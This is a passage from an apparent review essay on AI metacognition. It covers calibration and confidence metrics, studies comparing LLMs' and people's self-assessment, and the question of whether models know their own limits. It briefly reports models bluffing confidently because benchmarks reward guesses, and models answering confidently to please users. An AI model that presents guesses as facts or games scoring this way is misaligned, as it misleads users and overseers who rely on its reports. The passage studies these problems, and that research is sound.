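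Deciding how long to think is harder to explain this way. An ideal Bayesian agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its evidence, so it never needs to check its long division. A real agent does, and in the second step of metareasoning it has to predict how its own beliefs will change if it keeps thinking. That prediction is about the agent itself rather than the outside world, so real agents have a use for self-knowledge that ideal agents don't.

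But they don't have to make the prediction from scratch each time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a method that Russell and Wefald published in 1989 for working out parts of the metareasoning in advance, so that a system can quickly estimate what a computation would achieve. It also quotes their 1991 standard for judging an agent by its whole program instead of by each decision. An agent meets the standard if its program does as well in its environment as any program its hardware could run. The best program might reason explicitly about its own computations, or it might just follow routines that work well.

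Some habits involve self-monitoring because they depend on how the agent's own thinking is going. Continuing to think while two answers seem almost equally good is one example, whereas always checking long division twice depends on the type of problem. A program with the first habit is monitoring itself in the functional sense, even if it has no words or concepts for what it is doing.

This difference matters because general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar tasks. An agent can learn that long division often goes wrong only if it has experience of long division. On a completely new kind of problem, its only warning may be the state of its own thinking, such as several conflicting answers or no answer at all. Even to recognise that a problem is unfamiliar, the agent must compare it with what it has learned. This is a good reason to expect general intelligence to need some implicit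 monitoring, but not proof, since habits learned on old problems sometimes work on new ones. It is a much weaker reason to expect general intelligence to need an explicit model of oneself.

### When the agent has no probabilities to use

Metareasoning assumes that the agent can estimate probabilities and payoffs. Johnson and colleagues consider problems where it can't. One of their examples is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost the election and asks what might have caused the defeat. Ron can't list everything that could happen, let alone assign each possibility a probability, but he can still prepare for some of them.

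Johnson and colleagues give metacognition three jobs in such cases: choosing between conflicting rules of thumb, looking for missing information, and checking whether the result makes sense, since a strategy can stop working when conditions change. Ron, for instance, has to check whether he has the relevant facts for his scenarios.

Johnson and colleagues also attribute several failures of AI systems to weak metacognition. A system may give very different answers to similar questions, err consistently in one direction, or do worse in new situations. They expect a wiser system to notice when it is treating similar cases differently, look for gaps in its training data, and become less confident in new situations.

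This is plausible, but their paper is an opinion article that argues largely by analogy with people. It doesn't test whether systems with better metacognition make more robust decisions than otherwise similar systems. Other remedies might work too. For example, developers could reduce a bias with more varied training data, without making the system any better at reflecting on itself.

The argument also faces a regress. If a person needs a higher-level strategy to choose between two rules of thumb, she may need another to choose between two higher-level strategies, such as deferring to an expert and seeking a wider range of opinions. At some point she has to choose without a further strategy. If a trained habit can make that choice, it isn't obvious why a habit couldn't also choose between the original rules of thumb. Johnson and colleagues could reply that a person needs fewer higher-level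 strategies, because "consult someone who knows more" applies in medicine, law and plumbing. That would make metacognition very useful for a general intelligence with limited experience, but not strictly necessary.

Johnson and colleagues add that a system trained only on its outputs would often imitate a wise person's decisions without being wise itself. But if the imitation worked in every situation, the system's decisions would be as robust as the wise person's, and their objection would have to be about how it reached them.

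### The look-up-table objection

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses well without thinking. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, and the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply. Philosophers now call it Blockhead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses it to explain psychologism, the view that intelligence depends on a system's internal processing as well as its behavior.

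In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised this objection to Chen and colleagues' argument that AGI already exists. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Maudlin replies that a large enough lookup table could do any task that uses a keyboard, but only its programmers would be intelligent.

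Blockhead could also print "I don't know" whenever appropriate without monitoring anything. Someone who thinks metacognition is part of intelligence can use this to argue that behaving as if one knew one's limits isn't enough. But the example also implies that no conversational behavior strictly requires monitoring, which weakens the argument from metareasoning. And it can't show that Blockhead is unintelligent because it lacks metacognition in particular, since Blockhead doesn't reason or learn either.

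Blockhead would be too large to build. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would need 10,000^100 = 10^400 entries. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The paper proposes a measure of intelligence, which for a table is the logarithm of the number of entries divided by the number of bits they take up. Blockhead scores about 10^−400, which is effectively zero. If we accept this measure, we can deny that Blockhead is intelligent on the grounds that it uses too much storage for what it does, without first deciding whether intelligence requires metacognition.

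Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because his point is conceptual. He adds that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the visible universe, and gives LLMs as an example. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that a human-like Blockhead is at best a logical possibility and that LLMs are not simple look-up tables, though it accepts that behavior alone can never fully settle how a system works. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also finds strong evidence that LLMs don't always answer by looking things up.

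Maudlin is right that intelligence isn't defined as good behavior. But Blockhead is a poor guide to what real agents need. It doesn't have to track its own ignorance because its programmers considered every possible conversation in advance. Any system we can build has limited storage and will face situations that nobody prepared it for.

Maudlin also argues that how a system came about is relevant evidence. A quick look is usually enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if we know that many people make convincing imitations. This is a reason to test AI systems more carefully, not to reject them without testing. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) argues that more detailed behavioral tests can reveal internal processes, and could distinguish a look-up table from a real communicator. To test self-knowledge, researchers could keep a question the same, disrupt the processing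 a system uses to answer it, and see whether its confidence falls with its accuracy.

### Do language models have to give an answer?

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a much stronger claim about the difference between people and machines. They divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that LLMs do something fundamentally different at each. One stage is metacognition, which they think LLMs lack "entirely". They argue that an LLM that writes "I'm not sure" is not reporting an internal signal of confidence, and that LLMs have to make a prediction even where a person could withhold judgement.

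An LLM works by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, but the words it predicts can be "I don't know", which doesn't commit it to an answer. Its probabilities may also signal uncertainty. When it is about to name a capital city, it may give one name a 95% probability or spread its probability over several names. This signal is imperfect, because probability can also be spread over different wordings of the same answer. Ji and colleagues would count it as monitoring only if the model could use it, for instance by abstaining or searching for evidence. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does this, because it can't be inferred from the fact that the model predicts words.

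"Entirely" is also too strong. Johnson and colleagues, who are critical of AI metacognition, report that LLMs can monitor and control some of their own internal activity in neurofeedback experiments. The contrast with humans is weaker than it sounds, since people rarely choose "I don't know" when a wrong answer seems obvious, as in the bat-and-ball puzzle.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make two claims that need different evidence. They say that LLMs cannot track how reliable their own representations are. Researchers can test this by checking whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. They also argue that even a model with accurate, well-calibrated outputs would have the same underlying problem, because it would lack the processes by which people justify their beliefs. Exam scores could not refute this second claim, but the claim also doesn't imply that the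 model would make worse decisions.

They are equally sceptical that connecting LLMs to documents, tools and external memory would fix the problem, because they think it makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". In the exam example, though, access to a reliable book raised the student's score from 48 to 68 because she got more answers right. Ji and colleagues describe AI systems in which separate components retrieve evidence, check claims or stop the process. If a checker reliably catches a model's mistakes, the whole system may track its own ignorance even though the model alone doesn't. Anyone who claims that general intelligence requires self-monitoring therefore has to say whether the model itself must do it or only the system it is part of.

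### Are hallucinations like human mistakes?

Critics often cite hallucinations as evidence that LLMs lack general intelligence. Chen and colleagues reply that hallucinations are becoming less common and wouldn't disqualify a system anyway. In a passage that Elisa Freschi quotes on Daily Nous, they write that people also have false memories, biases and illusions, "often asserting them confidently". In a summary of their argument written for UC San Diego, Erika Johnson says that errors shouldn't rule out intelligence in machines if they don't rule it out in people.

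Freschi objects that the comparison relies on two meanings of "hallucinate". She argues that an LLM that hallucinates has picked the wrong statistical association, which is why its mistakes can be completely unlike human ones. Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, similarly argues that people say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think, while LLMs' errors come from a different process.

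They may be right about the causes, but an error with a different cause isn't stronger evidence against intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman insight with surprising errors that few people would make. Its definition of general intelligence resembles Legg and Hutter's, so a system with strange weaknesses could still qualify if it achieved a broad enough range of goals.

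Another Daily Nous commenter, nikolasdi, makes a more serious objection. A philosophy professor could say roughly where her answers might be incomplete, depending on her expertise. Nikolasdi bets that her warnings would match how often and how badly she actually errs, but claims that an LLM's errors are "completely unpredictable".

The exam shows why this matters more than the number of mistakes. If the student answers everything, she gets 31 questions wrong, but these are mostly on unfamiliar topics, so she can avoid most of her mistakes by leaving those questions blank, and score 48. Another student might also get 31 wrong but, like Anna in the earlier example, be unable to tell which answers to withhold, so the best he can do is leave the whole paper blank. Chen and colleagues' reply shows that 31 mistakes don't disqualify either student, but it doesn't address the difference in their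 ability to tell which answers to withhold.

However, the commenter offers no evidence for either half of the comparison. Experts can be overconfident too, and an LLM's errors could look random to a user even if the model's confidence predicted them. A fair test would compare the metacognitive sensitivity of professors and models on the same questions.

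## Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

In most recent tests, language models are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, so low confidence gives some warning of a mistake. The warning is weak for some models and subjects, and models are usually overconfident on hard questions, as people are. When researchers gave people and chatbots the same tasks in 2023 and 2024, neither group was consistently better at judging its own performance.

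### Getting a confidence level out of a model

One measure of an LLM's confidence is the probability it gives to each token, which is a word or part of a word. To get one figure for a whole answer, researchers often average the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average converted back to a probability is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.6. Averaging stops long answers from looking doubtful just because they contain more tokens, but the figure still depends partly on wording. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, calls it a measure of fluency and not a pure metacognitive signal. Some companies also hide these probabilities from outsiders.

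Anyone can instead ask the model how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. Steyvers and Peters argue in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) that this is the true test of a model's metacognitive confidence, because token probabilities require an outside observer to infer the uncertainty. But stated numbers are coarse. In a 2026 study by Dai that Cacioli cites, more than 78% of the confidence levels models gave on a 100-point scale were one of three round numbers.

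Researchers can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement showed that the model was guessing, but agreement doesn't prove an answer is right. When they asked the same model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered two or three, but the correct answer is one.

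### Scoring the confidence

The most common score for calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Anna, from the earlier example, was 70% confident in every answer and got 70% right, so her error is 0. Ben was 95% confident in his 70 right answers and 85% confident in his 30 wrong ones, so his error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. The choice of bins affects the result. If a single bin ran from 80% to 100%, Ben's error would be 0.22, the difference between his average confidence and his accuracy.

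Calibration error makes Anna look much better than Ben because it ignores sensitivity, while the Brier score combines calibration and sensitivity. To measure sensitivity alone, researchers often use type-2 AUROC, the area under the type-2 receiver operating characteristic curve. "Type 2" means that the judgement is about one's own answer rather than about the world. For each confidence level, the curve plots the share of right answers at or above that level against the share of wrong ones. The area under the curve is the chance of identifying the right answer from confidence alone, given a random pair with one right and one wrong answer. Anna scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and Ben scores 1.

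Type-2 AUROC tends to rise when a model is better at the task itself. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, therefore recommend the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, the measure of metacognitive efficiency that Fleming and colleagues used with brain-injured patients. A model that classifies sentences as positive or negative might, for example, label 84% of the positive sentences and 16% of the negative ones as positive. To calculate d′, researchers convert each percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve and subtract the second from the first, which gives about 1 − (−1) = 2.

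The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Servajean and Servajean tested Mistral-Medium on judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on judging whether sentences were positive. They found that Mistral-Medium had the higher efficiency on these tasks, but its type-2 AUROC was lower because its task was harder for it.

### Why Cacioli withdrew his efficiency ratios

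Cacioli tested four small open models on open-ended factual questions. He reported the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ but later withdrew it because it doesn't suit such questions.

The ratio compares two judgements. In the sentence task, the model decides between "positive" and "negative", which gives d′, and then rates its confidence in that decision, which gives meta-d′. A question such as "Who wrote this novel?" doesn't offer two alternatives from which to calculate d′. Researchers can work around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives, but both quantities then come from the same table of right and wrong answers at each confidence level, so the ratio is near 1 no matter how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli found that the small remaining differences almost perfectly followed another statistical property of the data, the relative spread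 of confidence among right and wrong answers.

He replaced the ratio with a measure from information theory:

Metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is how uncertain we are about whether an answer is right before we see the model's confidence. I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. It is highly confident in 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and less confident in the other 50, of which 10 are right. Before we see its confidence, the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Afterwards it is 0.72 bits, so the confidence has removed 28% of the uncertainty. For the four models, the share removed was between 15% and 30% on one set of questions.

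Cacioli later corrected a second mistake. The program that graded the answers often marked a right answer wrong when it appeared inside a longer sentence. According to human markers, it had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's measured accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and less accurate models no longer always had more informative confidence. The improved program still rejects some right answers, so small differences between the models mean little.

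His results on abstention are more robust. He measured confidence by token probability and kept only the most confident half of each model's answers.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on the most confident half | Metacognitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 30% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 26% |
| Gemma-2 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 15% |

Gemma-2 was the most accurate model when answering every question, but Llama-3-Instruct was more accurate when both withheld half their answers. Among the four models tested, those whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones gained more accuracy from abstaining. All four were small, so the same may not be true of the largest models.

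### Sensitivity in 33 models

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study of language models' self-knowledge by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that token probabilities predict fairly well whether an answer is right. Much of the later research has examined whether the confidence that models state in words or numbers is equally useful.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the widest recent comparison. In March and April 2026, it tested 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each from MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge. The models gave each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. Type-2 AUROC, which measures how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model whose confidence was no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus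 4.6.

The subject made a difference too:

| Subject group | Average type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

Difficulty doesn't seem to explain these differences in any simple way, since models were least accurate in applied subjects, where their confidence was most useful. Only the advantage of applied subjects over most of the others is statistically reliable.

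Profiles of individual models are much less reliable. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, a typical model's pattern of strengths in one half barely resembled its pattern in the other. The best models get about 95% of these questions right, which often leaves few errors per subject from which to judge their confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro did show a gap too large to be sampling noise. It scored 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485, about chance, on natural science, a difference that isn't visible in its overall score of 0.712.

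The method of asking also matters. For 20 of the models, Cacioli also had results from 524 other questions, where the model chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96% of its wrong ones, although Gemini made only 24 errors. On MMLU, both models' confidence was quite informative, with AUROCs of about 0.77. Across the 20 models, sensitivity on one test did not predict sensitivity on the other at all. This could mean that some models monitor their answers well but decide badly which ones to keep. But the two tests also used different questions, which could explain the result instead.

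Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three tasks with at least 10,000 sentences each. In one task, the models judged whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence. Their metacognitive efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. A score below 1 means that the models' confidence didn't reflect all the information behind their answers. The best scores are close to the average for Fleming and colleagues' healthy participants on the dots task, but the tasks are too different to rank people against models.

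Servajean and Servajean also told the models that one of the two possible answers was risky if wrong. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer on all three tasks, and the other two models did so in most cases. Switching answers at random would have made a model worse at telling the two kinds of sentence apart. In most comparisons that ability did not clearly change, which suggests that the models mainly switched the answers they were least sure of. If so, they were monitoring their uncertainty and also using it to control their answers.

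### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

A model can be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones and still be overconfident overall. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released up to mid-2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, but mostly underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

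Sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty and little else. They give the model a person's sex and current age and ask it to guess the person's age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the true probability. A guess about an 80-year-old man is quite likely to be within 20 years, but a guess about a newborn is very unlikely to be within one. When the guess had to be within a year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, while the true probability was about 10%.

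The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average accuracy 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models. The reasoning models' calibration error was 0.04, against 0.15 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, the worst of the chat models on this test, was 80% confident and 53% accurate, and its confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder. Reasoning may not fully explain the difference, because most of the chat models were also older.

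Some models' confidence ratings barely help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nursing licence exam, found that GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more for 99% of its right answers and 94% of its wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant, but withholding every answer rated below 8 would have removed only 4 of its 71 mistakes. Simhi and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues review, found that models sometimes hallucinate with high certainty, and that this happens consistently across models and tasks.

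### People and chatbots on the same tasks

Few studies of models' confidence include people, so Cash and colleagues tested both people and chatbots. In one study, 502 people predicted the winners of American football games, with about 50 new participants in each of ten weeks. In another, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars the day before the ceremony. In a third, 164 people had 15 seconds to guess what each of 20 rough sketches showed. Chatbots did the same tasks, once a week for the football, 15 times for the Oscars and 30 times for the sketches.

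People and chatbots gave a confidence level for each answer and afterwards estimated how many they had got right. The AUROCs below are averages across people, or across runs of a chatbot.

| Task | Who | Right answers | Estimate afterwards | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 0.62 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 0.61 |
| | Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0.62 |
| Oscars (out of 9) | People | 3.65 | 4.29 | 0.68 |
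| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.20 | 5.83 | 0.79 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6.13 | 6.13 | 0.63 |
| Sketches (out of 20) | People | 12.38 | 12.87 | 0.83 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 16.07 | 0.77 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 14.40 | 0.83 |

No group was best throughout. ChatGPT-3.5's confidence was a better guide than people's to which Oscar predictions were right, while ChatGPT-4's was a slightly worse guide than people's on the sketches. In Cash and colleagues' main analysis, which pooled each group's answers, the difference on the sketches was no longer statistically significant.

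Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but estimated that it had recognised 14 in 20. Its AUROC of 0.83 deserves little weight because the calculation had to exclude 11 of its 30 runs, which contained no right answers.

In the sketch game, people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after the 20 sketches. People's average estimate fell from 13.1 to 12.9, slightly closer to their actual average of 12.4. ChatGPT's rose from 13.2 to 16.1, although it had got only 12.5 right, and Gemini's rose from 10.0 to 14.4. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes Cash's illustration of a person who expects 18 right answers, gets 15 and afterwards estimates 16. People in the sketch game corrected themselves less than that, removing only about a third of their overestimate on average.

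The chatbots' results are less certain than the number of runs suggests. Fifteen runs of ChatGPT are less independent than answers from 15 people, and all of them concerned the same nine awards, so one lucky and confident choice could count 15 times. These chatbots also date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show whether current models still fail to learn from doing a task.

People and ChatGPT had difficulty with the same sketches and were overconfident about the same ones. Their overconfidence was correlated at 0.91 across the 20 words. At least on this task, a person could have anticipated much of ChatGPT's misplaced confidence.

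Confidence is harder to score when people and models rate the reliability of news sources. Loru and colleagues (2025), who include Quattrociocchi, compared such ratings. In the longer version of their reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the people in this comparison who withheld judgement gave reasons such as missing corroboration or the harm a mistake could do, while models tended to be confident even when the text they were given included warnings that the evidence was uncertain. The critics call this use of plausible language in place of evaluating the evidence "epistemia".

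That is a real difference in caution, but it doesn't measure calibration, which would require knowing how often the confident ratings were wrong. It is also in some tension with Servajean and Servajean's finding that models become more cautious when the instructions say a mistake would be risky. Models may be able to take the consequences of a mistake into account but often don't unless someone mentions them.

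### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech attribute confident errors partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it states.

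Their more general result links writing true statements to recognising them. They imagine using the model as a classifier on a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a high enough probability. They prove that:

Error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, E is the smallest number of wrong responses, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of such responses as valid or wrong and δ is close to zero, at least about 19.5% of the responses it generates must be wrong.

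An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), argues that good calibration leads to errors. Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if the model then picks a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. To avoid the error, it has to use its uncertainty to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else, so hallucinations are not inevitable for AI systems in general. However, such a system would imitate human writing poorly, and pretraining rewards close imitation.

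After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and accurate, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from abstaining. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Marking | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
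|---|---|---|
| One point for a right answer, nothing otherwise | 60 | 70 |
| One point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one | 60 | 40 |

Under the usual marking, wrong answers lose no points, so guessing always beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Kalai and colleagues expect developers who compete for high scores on such tests to produce models that bluff, as students do in exams. They think a separate test for hallucinations won't change this much as long as the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

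The proof about pretraining holds under its stated assumptions. The argument about benchmarks is less secure because it identifies an incentive without measuring its effect. Developers can choose to train for honesty even if it lowers some scores, and a model may also present guesses as facts for other reasons. The Association for Psychological Science suggests that a model might fail to detect that its answer is doubtful, or might answer confidently because it has been trained to please. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that a model will learn to fabricate detail if training rewards favour long, confident answers over accurate ones.

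### The effect of further training

Further training can damage calibration. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 2023, its probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Kalai and colleagues reproduce this comparison. Pretraining pushes a model towards accurate probabilities because it penalises the model for giving the actual next word too low a probability, while rewarding right answers does not have this effect.

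*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper by MIT researchers, provides more direct evidence. It found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and gives nothing for wrong ones, made models' calibration worse. Adding a reward for calibration improved it substantially while the models stayed accurate, including on kinds of question not used in training. Such a reward might subtract a Brier penalty, so that a wrong answer given at 90% confidence would lose 0.81 points and the same answer at 10% would lose only 0.01. The ordinary reward would score both the same. This is good evidence that the choice of reward causes some of the overconfidence, and that developers can reduce it without making models less capable.

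Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests as well. Each question would come with a confidence target, t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 75%, a mistake loses three points, as in the exam from the previous section, and with a target of 90% it loses nine. They want the target stated in the instructions because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty. A system that accurately estimates its chance of being right could then do well at every target.

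Some newer models seem to monitor their answers better, but a higher AUROC is not enough to establish this. A model's AUROC can rise because it assigns lower confidence to the mistakes it still makes, or just because it no longer makes the mistakes it was most confident about. To separate these two causes, Cacioli took questions that an older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence and checked how its successor handled them.

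AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 was more accurate and answered 83% of those questions correctly, but its confidence in the remaining errors barely fell. On questions that Gemma 3 had answered correctly but Gemma 4 got wrong, Gemma 4 was 91% confident on average.

AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798 between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and in this case monitoring did improve. The newer model corrected only 35% of the older one's confident mistakes, but its average confidence in those it still got wrong fell from 89% to 81%, which is still far too high for wrong answers. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were more accurate than 4.5, but their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

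## Do models know themselves, or only which questions are hard?

Question difficulty could also explain most of the evidence that models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Some questions are hard for almost every model, so a model that recognises hard questions can give useful confidence ratings without knowing anything about itself. When researchers control for this shared difficulty, they find little self-knowledge in what models report and somewhat more in their internal signals. Models also often fail to act on information about their own weaknesses, even when researchers give it to them.

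### Two models with interchangeable confidence

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both get the same 60 right and the same 20 wrong. On the other 20, only one model is right each time, and each model is right on ten. Both give high confidence ratings to the 60 easy questions and low ratings to the other 40. Each model's type-2 AUROC is then 0.93, higher than any of the 33 models in Cacioli's comparison. But the two models could swap confidence ratings and get the same scores, because neither model's ratings separate the disputed questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

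This hardly matters for deciding when to abstain, because either model can withhold its 40 doubtful answers and lose only ten right ones. It matters more for deciding which model should answer. A user who sends each disputed question to one of the two at random will get about 70 right answers in total, but could get 80 if each model's confidence reflected its own strengths.

### Twenty models judge what they can answer

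*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested whether models have this more personal kind of knowledge. Individuated metacognition here means a model's ability to judge whether it can answer a particular question, without trying it, more accurately than it could by relying only on the difficulty that all models recognise. The 20 models tested ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions came from six benchmarks, one each on general knowledge, academic knowledge, law and scientific programming, and two on mathematics. Each benchmark supplied between 421 and 1,000 questions.

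Before attempting each question, the models answered yes or no when asked whether they could solve it. On every benchmark except law, the researchers also took questions that a model had answered correctly with extra information, such as a Wikipedia passage, and asked whether it could have answered them correctly without that information.

Moran and Whiting first examined whether the models agreed about which questions were hard. Counting matching answers would be misleading, because two models that rank the questions identically will still disagree about 40% of them if one answers yes to 80% and the other to 40%. The researchers therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes or no shows whether a hidden, continuous judgement falls above or below a cut-off, and estimates how closely those judgements agree. They then used factor analysis to see how many separate patterns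 these correlations contained.

On general knowledge, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation. The models seemed to share one scale of difficulty and to differ mainly in their threshold for answering yes rather than no. The pattern was weaker for academic knowledge and law. The mathematics and programming results did not fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat that part as exploratory.

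The shared scale wasn't very accurate either. On general-knowledge questions, the models' collective confidence correlated at 0.59 with their collective success. The correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models agreed, so much of it came from questions that were trivial or impossible for almost every model.

The main test compared models two at a time. If models know their own strengths, when one answers yes and another no, the first should be more likely to succeed where the second fails. The test used Kendall's tau, which is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in success and 1 if they match perfectly. The average was only 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on the harder mathematics benchmark.

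Even this small effect may not reflect self-knowledge. A weak model that always answers "no" is less confident and less successful than a strong one, even though its answer is the same for every question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics one. They also calculated what tau would be if each model's confidence predicted its success as well as it actually did, but the models had no shared pattern of which questions were hard. On general knowledge, this hypothetical tau was clearly higher than the actual one, which suggests that almost all the predictive power came from shared difficulty.

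One model's confidence therefore predicted another model's success about as well as it predicted its own. In a further test, the researchers asked selected models about each question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a measure of confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models predicted the selected model's success better than its own judgement did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.62 for its own judgement and 0.75 for the group's. The group has an advantage because averaging over many models removes some noise, but a model with substantial private knowledge of its abilities should have been able to overcome it.

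### Solving the problem to find out

On the easier mathematics benchmark, differences in confidence did predict which of two equally accurate models would succeed. The effect was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median tau was 0.129. It was not statistically significant when both models were of the same type. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often tried to solve it and based their answer on the attempt.

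The researchers call this a workaround, because they wanted to measure whether a model can assess its ability without using it. That is the right standard for some purposes, such as deciding whether to pass a problem on, since a model that has to solve the problem first has already done the work that passing it on should save. But if the decision is whether to submit an answer, it makes sense to try the problem first. People do this too. Ackerman's participants, for instance, gave an answer before deciding whether to withdraw it.

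The yes-or-no format could also have hidden some self-knowledge. A model that is 95% sure of one answer and 55% sure of another might respond yes to both. The comparison between models used only each model's most likely response to each question, so it couldn't show whether a model was close to giving a different one. Some questions may also have become ambiguous without the passages that originally accompanied them. The results are strong evidence that these models' simple statements about what they can do contain little knowledge specific to themselves, but more detailed measures might detect more.

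For example, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that confidence still predicted correctness, with an overall AUROC of about 0.88, after the researchers adjusted for how strongly the evidence in each case favoured an answer. Missing information lowered confidence by about five points, but conflicting information had no clear effect. The adjustment didn't test whether another model's confidence would have predicted the same successes, so the result doesn't contradict Moran and Whiting.

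### Signals that do not reach the answer
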